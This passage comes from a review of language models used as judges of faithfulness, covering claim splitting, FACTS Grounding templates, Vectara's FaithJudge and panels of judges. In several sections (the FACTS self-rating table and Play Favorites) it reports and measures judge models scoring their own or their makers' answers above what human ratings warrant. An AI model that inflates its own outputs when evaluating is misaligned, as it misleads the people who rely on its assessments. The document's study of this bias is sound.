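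Listing the transcript's facts first worked better. The researchers' pipeline extracts the facts, grades their importance and checks the note for each one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and only 2.7% of the complete ones, and cost $0.45 per note. A single prompt that gave similar instructions and let the model reason flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones, for under five cents per note. These rates come from notes with one planted flaw. On real notes from commercial products, false alarms at the same settings rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt.

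Most of the gain came from judging each fact separately, not from having a list. When an ordinary judge was given a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate "present" or "absent" on each fact gave 0.786. Results from Zhang's prompts, which ask for the verdict early, may therefore understate how much splitting the reference can help.

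The pipeline was worse at catching unfaithful content. When it judged notes by the share of listed facts it found in them, it scored only 0.661 on added or altered facts, below all eight ordinary judges. An invented detail doesn't reduce the number of real facts that a note covers, just as mentioning Florida removes nothing from the Apollo answer. The single prompt avoided this problem and scored 0.978, so a judge can look for omissions without getting worse at catching added or altered facts.

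### Splitting the answer when omissions don't count

Older evidence suggests that, for a pure faithfulness check, splitting the answer instead of reading it whole helps some judges and hurts others. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, checked claims from Wikipedia with two small specialised models. Splitting each claim into about four parts raised the balanced accuracy of the weaker model, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of the stronger model, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%.

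They explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity k. The gain from splitting is then

A(part) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e),

where e is the error from finding evidence once, and E is the larger error from splitting the text and finding evidence for every part. Suppose e is 5% and E is 10%. A weak judge that is right on 80% of whole texts and 90% of parts gains 5 points (0.81 − 0.76). A strong judge, at 90% and 93%, loses about 2 (0.837 − 0.855).

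Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors by dropping context. If "All three men walked on the Moon" becomes "They walked on the Moon", a judge may take "they" to mean Armstrong and Aldrin and mark the false claim as supported. Hu and colleagues also found that splitting can lose causal links and repeat information needlessly.

Part of E disappears when the judge already has the source, as in most faithfulness checks. Even then, *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in GPT-4's results when GPT-4 checked each part of a claim against a supplied document, at two to four times the cost. These judges are old, and Zhang's TruthfulQA results are a little more favourable to checking claim by claim. A list of claims can also be worth the extra cost if someone needs to see which statement failed.

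### Saying whether omissions count

A guideline prompt for faithfulness needs only the line from the Apollo example, "Ignore anything the answer leaves out." Where completeness matters, the rule needs to name the label:

> If the answer leaves out anything in the reference that the question asks for, reply "partially supported", even if everything it says is correct.

Because of the words "that the question asks for", the Sydney Harbour Bridge answer doesn't have to mention the arch. Without some such limit, a judge that compares an answer with a long passage will flag too many omissions. When Fox and colleagues had their pipeline flag missing facts of medium importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of the complete ones.

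The label "partially supported" is confusing because it covers two different problems. In Zhang's test it mostly means that something is missing from the answer, while in the TREC comparisons it means that the answer contains something the passage doesn't support. An editor would fix the first by adding text and the second by removing it, so the label alone is of little use to them.

It is safer to ask about support and coverage separately and report a score for each. Upadhyay and colleagues did this at TREC 2025, where the coverage score counted how many vital facts the answer included. That score needs checking against human judgments too. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) found that a model matching key facts to answers chose "partial support" more often than NIST's annotators did.

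## FACTS Grounding: choosing a prompt by human ratings and testing for self-preference

FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind's public ranking of language models, also checks support and coverage separately. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, in which models answer requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (2,500 on average). Outside annotators wrote the 1,719 prompts, each with an instruction to rely only on the document. About half of the prompts involve medical or legal documents. Google published 860 prompts and kept the rest private, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

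The benchmark first checks whether an answer meets the request, to exclude replies that are faithful but useless, such as saying that a company "faced challenges" when asked why its revenue fell. Three judges from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare each answer with a baseline answer. If all three find major problems, the benchmark counts the answer as unfaithful.

This filter is very lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 labelled answers. Their error rates are consistent with 150 of these being inadequate, of which Claude caught 37%, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 19%. The filter removes an answer only if all three models judge it inadequate, so it can catch at most 19% of the inadequate answers. The researchers intended it to remove only the worst ones.

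The same three models then judge whether the document supports every claim that needs support. Each judge scores a model by the share of the model's answers that pass, and the benchmark averages the three scores.

### Seven templates and three judges

To choose the wording for the faithfulness check, the researchers tried seven templates on 402 answers that people had labelled:

- **Response-level:** judge the whole answer, thinking step by step.
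- **Implicit span-level:** label each sentence, then give an overall verdict, all in one reply.
- **Span-level:** check each part of the answer in a separate call and point to the evidence.
- **JSON:** label each sentence "supported", "unsupported", "contradictory" or not in need of evidence, with a reason and a quotation. (JSON is a structured data format.)
- **JSON (alt):** an earlier-style variant of the same task, without the instruction to be "very strict".
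- **JSON with double-check:** ask again, in a new call, whether the quotation implies the sentence.
- **SimpleQA:** a template from a benchmark of short factual questions.

The JSON template is the closest to a guideline prompt. It requires the quotation to imply the whole sentence and rules out world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", so the verdict on the Florida example could still depend on what the judge counts as trivial.

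The paper treats "accurate" as the positive class, so its false positives are unfaithful answers that the judge passed. The table converts the paper's figures to the measures defined earlier, and each cell gives recall, false positive rate and macro F1, in per cent.

| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 27 / 7 / 61.9 | 5 / 4 / 48.8 | 6 / 1 / 51.5 |
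| Implicit span-level | 55 / 11 / 70.2 | 13 / 1 / 56.7 | 13 / 3 / 55.4 |
| Span-level | 79 / 22 / 68.9 | 21 / 10 / 55.8 | 35 / 10 / 63.1 |
| JSON | 66 / 35 / 56.0 | 44 / 5 / 71.5 | 68 / 17 / 69.7 |
| JSON (alt) | 53 / 31 / 55.4 | 31 / 4 / 66.0 | 47 / 12 / 66.8 |
| JSON with double-check | 74 / 49 / 49.5 | 63 / 21 / 64.9 | 82 / 39 / 57.6 |
| SimpleQA | 11 / 1 / 55.4 | 6 / 1 / 51.5 | 2 / 1 / 47.0 |

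No template was best for every judge. Jacovi and colleagues used the JSON template for Gemini and GPT-4o and the implicit span-level template for Claude, which scored 14 points lower with JSON. A judge that passed every response would have a macro F1 of about 46, so several combinations of judge and template were nearly useless.

The response-level and implicit span-level templates define accuracy the same way and differ mainly in whether the judge has to label each sentence. Labelling sentences at least doubled recall for all three judges. This supports claim-by-claim checking more strongly than the older experiments did, perhaps because the answers here are long. None of the templates printed in the paper is a bare prompt, so the test can't isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning.

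The strict JSON template had higher recall than its variant for all three judges, with somewhat more false alarms. Strictness may not be the only cause, because the strict template also has an extra worked example and lacks the variant's instruction to give a near-miss quotation when a sentence is unsupported.

Double-checking caught even more errors but also produced far more false alarms, probably because the second call included only the quotation. For the Apollo answer, a judge might support "20 July" by quoting the sentence that begins "Four days later". That quotation doesn't imply the landing date without the launch date, so the second call would reject the correct date.

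The choice of template also depended on the measure. By balanced accuracy, Claude would have done better with the span-level template (78.3%, against 71.8% for the one chosen) and Gemini slightly better with the double-check (70.8% against 69.2%). Collot and colleagues' argument for balanced accuracy applies directly because the benchmark is meant to compare systems. By their formula, the three chosen judges would together shrink a true 10-point gap between two models to about 4.4 points.

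### Why the choice needs held-out ratings

People hadn't labelled the leaderboard answers, so results there could show only which models scored highest with each template. Choosing a template by those results could have let Google favour its own models, which were on the leaderboard. Choosing by agreement with human labels on separate answers avoids that problem.

The winning template's score in the selection test still overstates how good it is. Suppose seven templates all have a true macro F1 of 65, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If those errors are independent, the best of the seven will score about 69 on average. The researchers would then report 69 for a template whose true score is 65, and they could discover the error only by testing the template on a further set of labelled answers.

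The chosen templates' macro F1 scores of about 70 are probably a little too high, because they were measured on the same answers used to choose the templates. They are also imprecise, because the error rates imply only about 62 unfaithful answers. Claude's recall of 55% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 67%. Testing on different material can change scores even more than chance does. For example, GPT-4o with a FACTS prompt did far better on RAGTruth than on FaithBench.

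### How the judges rated their own answers

Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies because models tend to favour their own writing. They report that the judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, but they don't explain how they calculated this. The next table shows the scores of the three judge models that were also evaluated. These scores are averaged over the public and private prompts, before any disqualification.

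| Answers written by | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 74.6 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 73.3 | 85.0 |

Gemini was lenient and GPT-4o strict with every model, so comparing how far each judge scored its own answers above the other two models' answers with how far the other judges did is fairer than comparing raw scores. Claude scored its own answers 4.0 points above the average of the others, while the other judges scored them 0.6 points below, a difference of 4.6. The difference was 3.8 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Gemini.

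These estimates are rough. Claude's, for example, is 6.9 on the public prompts and 2.4 on the private ones. Claude may also have detected real strengths in its own answers that the other judges missed, which can't be checked without human ratings.

Averaging changed Claude's result. Claude would have ranked itself first on the public prompts, with 87.7%, if it had been the only judge. With all three judges and both sets of prompts, it came fourth with 82.2%, just behind Gemini 1.5 Pro at 82.7%.

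Averaging three judges' scores leaves a third of any one judge's bias in the result. For Claude that would be about 1.5 points, three times the gap between it and Gemini. The biases cancel only if each tested model has a judge that favours it by the same amount. A majority vote, which the company Vectara uses, would discard one judge's biased verdict whenever the other two disagreed with it.

Jacovi and colleagues also combined the judges' six rankings (three judges, two sets of prompts) by comparing models in pairs, and got the same order as from the averages. Disqualifying inadequate answers lowered the models' scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental from second to first, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

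### Separating self-bias from quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to measure what the FACTS scores leave unclear. Nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers. The same nine models then rated the answers as judges. In simplified form, the statistical model is:

judge's score = a + b × human score + self-bias + family bias

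Here, a is the judge's general leniency and b is how closely its scores follow human scores. Self-bias applies only to the judge's own answers, and family bias only to answers from other models by the same maker. The researchers estimated all four from the data and also adjusted for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness or faithfulness.

In their illustration, b is 0.8, self-bias is 0.25 and a is zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own. If people instead rate the judge's answer at 0.3 and the other model's at 0.6, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48, and we can see the bias only by comparing these scores with the human ones.

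Across all the qualities rated, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges favoured their makers' other models. The effects were small, but most scores were between 0.90 and 1. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about the size of the bias.

For faithfulness, however, GPT and Claude judges showed little or no self-bias, while Mistral Large showed more than it did on other qualities. Llama 3 8B had a strong bias against itself, rating its own answers as less faithful than the human scores warranted. Self-preference evidently varies with what is being judged. For most judges it was also weaker on summaries than on open-ended questions, although the summarization data were older and the models may have seen them in training.

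However, the human ratings of faithfulness are a weak reference. All three raters agreed on 83% of the answers, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15 because nearly every answer got a high rating. If the raters miss a real difference in faithfulness that the judge detects, the statistical model can count the judge's higher score for the more faithful answer as bias.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the main analysis with ratings from other makers' models in place of the human scores, and found similar biases. This check is useful, but only as independent as those models are. The faithfulness prompt always asked for reasoning before the verdict, so the study also can't show whether another type of prompt would reduce self-bias.

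### Errors that every judge shares

Averaging the verdicts of several judges reduces only the errors that differ between them. If GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all accept "lifted off from Florida" because it is true, even though it isn't in the source, the averaged verdict is wrong too.

If n judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average of their verdicts is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For example, when ρ is 0.5, three judges count as 1.5 independent judges, and adding more can never raise that number above 2.

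Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated judges' errors are for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge chose the better of two answers on 400 items and was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation of their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In a larger group of six, the errors of judges from different makers were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Using several companies' models may help against self-preference, but it doesn't make the judges independent.

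The items in that study tested preference rather than faithfulness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to faithfulness judging, in which judges decided whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

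The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli also tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each one's error pattern, but these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not make the judges much more independent. A third of the items were those on which people disagreed most, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible readings.

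Jacovi and colleagues don't report how often their judges made the same mistake. With the chosen templates, Claude passed 45% of the unfaithful answers, Gemini 56% and GPT-4o 32%. All three would pass the same unfaithful answer about 8% of the time if their errors were independent, and 32% of the time if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

### Version 2: two judges and a revised prompt

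Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark on 9 December 2025. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) say in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that the documents and requests stayed the same, but two newer judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, replaced the original three. They also say they "slightly modified" the judge prompt, but not how.

They tested the old and new prompts on 320 human-rated answers, about 68 of them unfaithful. Each cell again gives recall, false positive rate and macro F1. The first two are calculated from the published precision and recall.

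| Judge | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 / 7 / 61.8 | 68 / 27 / 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38 / 13 / 63.4 | 49 / 17 / 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 / 8 / 64.9 | 46 / 17 / 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 / 10 / 63.4 | 10 / 5 / 51.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 / 1 / 56.9 | 18 / 7 / 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 29 / 12 / 59.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 / 21 / 53.2 | – |

(The paper lists Gemini 2.5 Flash with the old prompt twice, at 63.4 and 54.8. The table uses the higher result.)

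The new prompt changed GPT-5's results most. GPT-5 caught 68% of the unfaithful answers instead of 28%, but also flagged 27% of the faithful ones. Its macro F1 rose by only 3 points, while its balanced accuracy rose from about 60% to 70%. The same prompt cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's recall from 34% to 10%. As in the first version, researchers could not have found the right prompt for one judge by testing prompts on another.

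The three original judges did much worse here than they had a year earlier in the test that selected their templates, with macro F1 scores falling from about 70 to between 53 and 60. The selection effect described above may explain some of that fall, but the new answers may also have been harder to judge, and Cheng and colleagues don't say whether each old judge kept its own template.

The false alarms also lower scores on the leaderboard. At the measured rates, a model whose answers were all faithful would score about 78%, because the judges would wrongly flag 17% and 27% of them. The rates will differ from model to model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's top score of 74.2% in the published ranking doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers were unfaithful.

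Dropping Claude from the panel also removed some of the protection against self-preference. The top four models in the published ranking come from Google and OpenAI, which also made the two judges, while Anthropic and xAI have no model on the panel. Bias toward a judge's own maker can't explain the whole ranking, since Claude 4.5 Opus, at 62.1%, beat GPT-5.1 by 12 points. But Cheng and colleagues publish only averaged scores, so readers can't repeat the comparison that the first version allowed.

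Another benchmark in the suite compares short answers with a reference and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its only judge. A panel of models from three companies had produced the same ranking as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

### Choosing judges for each answer

Instead of giving every judge an equal say on every answer, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, choose a panel for each one. (The lead author is not the Li of the survey cited at the start.) The method, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, has four steps:

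1. Ten models score answers that people have already rated.
2. For each judge, a program learns to predict from features such as length, vocabulary and topic whether its score will be close to the human one.
3. For a new answer, the program selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability.
4. It averages their scores, giving more weight to the judges it expects to be more reliable.

On the faithfulness of RAG answers, the selected panels had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human ratings. Fixed weights learned from human ratings gave 0.65, the best single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave 0.63, and averaging all ten judges gave 0.58. The average is an easy baseline to beat because three of the ten judges had a tau of 0.11 or less.

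Most of the gain over a single judge came from one of the three datasets, CAQA, which has program-generated questions. On RAGTruth, the panels scored 0.57 and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 0.56. On HaluEval, the panels scored 0.77 and GPT-OSS-120B alone scored 0.78.

The method did not help with summaries, where its tau was 0.54, compared with 0.55 or 0.56 for the fixed panels and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. Li and colleagues write that their method beat every baseline on every task, but their appendix contradicts this. The method also needs human ratings for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subjects.

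All the judges examined, and the selected panels, agreed less with people as RAG answers grew longer. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave full marks to too many long answers that were partly unfaithful. The program learned to avoid it in those cases, which helps as long as another judge rates the answer correctly.

A simpler rule, the majority vote, may be enough in practice. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose between a majority vote and more elaborate ways of combining judges. Given 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets, it chose the majority vote every time.

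## Published prompts and human-marked examples: Vectara's tests

Developers who need a faithfulness judge often start from a published prompt. In 2025, Tamber and colleagues tested three of these prompts on the same data. They also found that a judge does much better when given other answers based on the same source, with the errors marked by people.

Nearly all the researchers did this work at Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. But they report weak results for Vectara's own detector, so there is little sign that the company's commercial interest shaped the findings.

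### Three prompts and six judges

The prompts differ in how the judge works through a summary:

- **RAGAS:** the judge checks a list of claims. Llama 3.3 70B made the list beforehand, whichever model was the judge.
- **FACTS:** the judge labels each sentence and gives a reason and a quotation. This is the JSON template that Google DeepMind chose for GPT-4o.
- **Luo:** the step-by-step prompt from 2023, which covers the whole summary at once.

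Tamber and colleagues slightly reworded the published prompts to suit summaries and get clearer final answers. They used human-labelled summaries from four sets, which were the newest part of AggreFact, RAGTruth, the meeting summaries in TofuEval-MeetingBank, and FaithBench. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four sets. The judge o3-mini-high is a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, set to high effort.

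| Judge | RAGAS | FACTS | Luo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini-high | 72.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Luo's prompt, the oldest of the three, had the best average for four of the six judges. But across the 24 combinations of judge and dataset, it came first in only 11, while the FACTS prompt came first in 7 and the RAGAS prompt in 6.

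The choice of prompt can also change the size of the gap between two judges. GPT-4o beat Qwen 2.5 72B by 2 points with Luo's prompt and by 9 with the FACTS prompt.

Llama 3.1 8B scored about 9 points higher with RAGAS than with the other prompts. But a model almost nine times its size had already split the summaries into claims, so the result doesn't show that a small judge benefits from splitting summaries itself.

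The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning either. The FACTS prompt also asks for a reason for each sentence, defines support more strictly, and uses a different output format.

### FaithBench: summaries on which detectors disagreed

FaithBench strongly affected these averages. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Tamber's paper, collected ten language models' summaries of 75 short passages. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Some of the passages are easy to misread. One mentions a song called "Hourglass" next to an unrelated James Taylor album of the same name, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album.

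To find difficult cases, they ran five automatic detectors on a larger collection: two Google models, Vectara's HHEM, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed those that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of sport.

This selection excludes most obvious errors. It also tends to exclude errors that all five detectors missed, since those cause no disagreement. FaithBench therefore consists of disputed cases, which aren't necessarily the hardest. The five detectors used to select them are at a particular disadvantage, because whenever they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

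Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the errors. Two or three of them read each summary and gave every suspect passage one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Contradicts the source, or has no support there or in general knowledge | Penguins cannot fly | No birds can fly |
| Benign | Absent from the source, but true or sensible enough that a reader would accept it | President Biden visited Japan | Joe Biden was in Japan |
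| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is an error | 2 hours 45 minutes late | Almost 3 hours late |

In the Apollo answer, "Florida" would be benign and the moonwalk claim unwanted.

The annotators first worked alone, and in some batches their agreement was no better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements but did not have to resolve them. After that, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for telling unwanted summaries from consistent ones, and lower when the other labels were included.

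Some published examples show how similar benign and unwanted additions can be. An annotator labelled it benign to call *Finding Dory* a film when the source didn't say so. But describing 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere in February 2020 as cases of a "disease" was labelled unwanted, though a reader could infer that just as easily. Tamber and colleagues also noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench, so even an ideal judge would score below 100%.

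### How strict each prompt made GPT-4o

Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. Their main test used the 396 unwanted and 203 consistent summaries and left out the other 151. The published balanced accuracy and macro F1 are enough to estimate GPT-4o's recall and false positive rate on this set.

| Prompt | Balanced accuracy | Recall (estimate) | False positive rate (estimate) |
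|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 62.5% | 29% | 3% |
| FACTS | 65.9% | 37% | 5% |
| RAGAS | 65.3% | 46% | 15% |

With every prompt, GPT-4o missed more than half of the unwanted summaries. The prompts seem to have changed mainly how readily it flagged a summary, and because it missed so many on this set, flagging more often improved its results.

On RAGTruth, the same strictness hurt GPT-4o's results: it scored 85.1% with Luo's prompt and only 75.7% with RAGAS. False alarms probably accumulate when a judge checks claims separately. If it wrongly flags 3% of supported claims and one flag is enough to fail a summary, a faithful summary with ten claims fails 26% of the time.

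The selection of FaithBench may also have put Luo's prompt at a disadvantage, because the GPT judges that helped choose the passages used that prompt. Without FaithBench, Luo's prompt has the best average for all four larger judges, at 82.4% for GPT-4o, 81.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B, 80.5% for o3-mini-high and 78.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. The claim that Llama 3.3 does best with the FACTS prompt therefore depends on a single unusual dataset.

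### The same names for different prompts

Bao and colleagues had already compared prompts on FaithBench. With GPT-4o as the judge, RAGAS scored 62.3%, Luo's prompt 56.2% and the FACTS prompt 52.2%. The FACTS prompt was therefore little better than guessing, although it narrowly came first for GPT-4o in the later test.

Differences in scoring explain part of this. Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as unfaithful and benign ones as faithful, and used the most severe label from any annotator. The two teams probably also used different prompts under the same names. Luo and colleagues published both a plain prompt and a step-by-step one, and Bao and colleagues describe the one they used as "non-reasoning". They call their FACTS prompt chain-of-thought, which fits Google DeepMind's response-level template better than its JSON template. In Jacovi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was far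 more lenient with the response-level template, which would help explain the low score.

If that is right, Bao and colleagues came close to comparing a bare prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt. All four of their OpenAI judges scored lower with chain-of-thought, by 0.7 to 4.0 points. Bao and colleagues suggest that models may be misled by their own hallucinations while reasoning. Two of the judges, o1-mini and o3-mini, were reasoning models and would have reasoned with either prompt, so a difference in the wording of the instructions is at least as likely to explain their lower scores.

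Vectara also scored the judges on single sentences, where RAGAS with GPT-4o fell from 62.3% on whole summaries to 50.0%, no better than guessing. It evidently flagged the right summaries without reliably finding the faulty sentences. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted any sentence that RAGAS didn't explicitly check as passed. Still, the result is a reason to check each failed claim on the list before using it to correct an answer.

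### FaithJudge: showing the judge marked answers to the same source

Luo and colleagues had tried adding labelled examples to their prompt in 2023, but gave up because the results changed with the number, order and labels of the examples. Tamber and colleagues used examples of a more specific kind. Their method, FaithJudge, has four steps:

1. Several models summarise the same article.
2. People mark the errors in each summary, label them, link them to the relevant part of the article and add short notes.
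3. The prompt gives the judge the article, these marked summaries and a new, unmarked summary.
4. The judge explains its reasoning and decides whether the new summary is consistent.

For the Apollo passage, one marked answer might contain "from Cape Canaveral, Florida" with the note "benign: not in the passage". Another might include the claim that Collins explored the surface, with the note "unwanted: only Armstrong and Aldrin landed". A judge given both notes is very unlikely to miss the same two problems in the Apollo answer.

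FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so Tamber and colleagues could test the method by hiding the labels of one summary and showing the judge the other nine with their labels. The next table compares each judge's balanced accuracy using this method with its best result from the three published prompts.

| Judge | Best published prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |
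| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The gains are far larger than the differences between the published prompts. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that did not benefit, perhaps because it could not use such a long prompt. Size alone can't be the reason, because Qwen 2.5 7B, which is about the same size, gained 14 points.

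### Rebuilding the 84%

Tamber and colleagues also published how often o3-mini-high flagged summaries with each human label.

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 | 81.3% |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 | 56.7% |
| Benign | 84 | 34 | 40.5% |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 | 13.3% |

The judge was right on 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (81.3%) and on 176 of 203 consistent ones (86.7%). The two rates average 84.0%.

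Without examples, o3-mini-high's best score of 68.8% corresponds to a recall of about 44% and a false positive rate of about 6%. FaithJudge therefore caught nearly twice the share of errors, but also raised roughly twice as many false alarms. It still flagged fewer summaries than the annotators did.

The main score leaves out the 84 benign summaries, which matter most for the question of true but unsupported details. The strict definition counts them as unfaithful, while a lenient user might count them as faithful. The judge did not consistently follow either rule, and missed 50 of the 84 under the strict one. Including them lowers balanced accuracy to 80.4% under the strict rule and 80.0% under the lenient one.

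When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a third possible verdict, the judge gave that label to only 10 of the 84 benign summaries and labelled 51 of them consistent. It rarely identified benign details in a new summary, even though it was given marked summaries of the same article, which could include such details with explanatory notes. Tamber and colleagues decided to use the method only for yes-or-no verdicts. The labels are part of the difficulty, because the annotators agreed least on these cases.

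For its leaderboard, Vectara counts both benign and questionable summaries as unfaithful. On the leaderboard's slightly smaller set of articles, o3-mini-high scored 77.6% with FaithJudge and 65.2% with the FACTS prompt. These scores include the cases left out of the 84.0% figure, so the 12.4-point gain is a better guide to how much the human-marked examples help under a strict definition.

### Why the examples might help

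Tamber and colleagues varied the number of marked summaries in the prompt. With more examples, the judge caught notably more of the unwanted summaries, while its accuracy on consistent ones fell only slightly. (Their last data point, with ten examples, isn't a fair test, because the tenth example is the summary under judgment, complete with its labels.)

The gain has two plausible explanations. The examples may teach the judge what these annotators count as an error, as guidelines do. They may also reveal the answer, because if several models make the same mistake about an article, the judge can compare the new summary with the marked ones instead of finding the mistake itself. FaithBench is likely to contain many repeated mistakes, since a confusing detail like the two "Hourglass" entries can mislead several models in the same way.

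Marked summaries of other articles would separate the two effects, because a judge could learn the annotators' standards from them but not the errors in summaries of the article at hand. Tamber and colleagues didn't test this, though most users could supply only examples from other articles.

The gains were smaller on RAGTruth, which has answers from six models to each task. The judge was o3-mini-high throughout.

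| RAGTruth task | FACTS prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of businesses from structured data | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| Answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |

Luo's prompt was a stronger baseline than FACTS for the summaries. In the main comparison, o3-mini-high scored 83.2% on RAGTruth summaries with Luo's prompt and 79.8% with FACTS. The test of marked examples used a different selection of summaries, but marked examples may beat the best plain prompt by only about 2 points here, which would hardly justify the annotation work for ordinary summaries.

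### Judging models that nobody has annotated

FaithJudge needs human-labelled answers for every source. This rules it out for most working RAG systems, because each new question brings up new passages that have no labelled answers. It suits a fixed benchmark much better, since people only have to label answers for each source once, and the judge can then assess any number of new models on the same sources.

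Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) ranked 46 models in July 2025 by their answers to 511 tasks from FaithBench and RAGTruth. The ranking puts GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead of OpenAI's newer o3 and o4-mini. This has some support from FaithBench's human annotators, who found more fully consistent summaries from GPT-3.5 Turbo than from any of the other nine models they checked.

The 84.0% may not hold for the newer models, because the hidden summary and the marked ones in that test came from the same group of ten models. A later model may make mistakes that none of those ten made, and the examples would then help less.

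In a worked example from a newer model, the judge does fairly well. A late 2025 poster by Tamber and colleagues presents its verdict on Grok-3's summary of a news story about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The judge flagged that the summary dropped "reportedly" from the source's description of a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic", and that it changed "no reports of casualties" to "no casualties". It also rejected the claim that the plant was "relocated" from the city of Xiamen, because the plant had only been planned for there. This objection is debatable, since the article says that the authorities decided to "relocate the factory". The summary fails on the other two points anyway, so a yes-or-no score wouldn't show whether the third was sound.

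The leaderboard's percentages also depend heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's answers with the FaithJudge prompt. The table gives the number of answers flagged out of 511.

| Answers written by | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
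| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The failure rate of o3-mini-high is 5.7%, 12.5% or 18.4%, depending on which model judges it. The ranking varies less, since all three judges put Llama last and differ only on the first two places. The results show no obvious self-preference, as o3-mini-high and Gemini each ranked the other first.

A majority vote of these three judges beat o3-mini-high alone on three of the four sets of tasks, by up to 3 points, but Tamber and colleagues kept the single judge to save money.

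### Small trained detectors as a baseline

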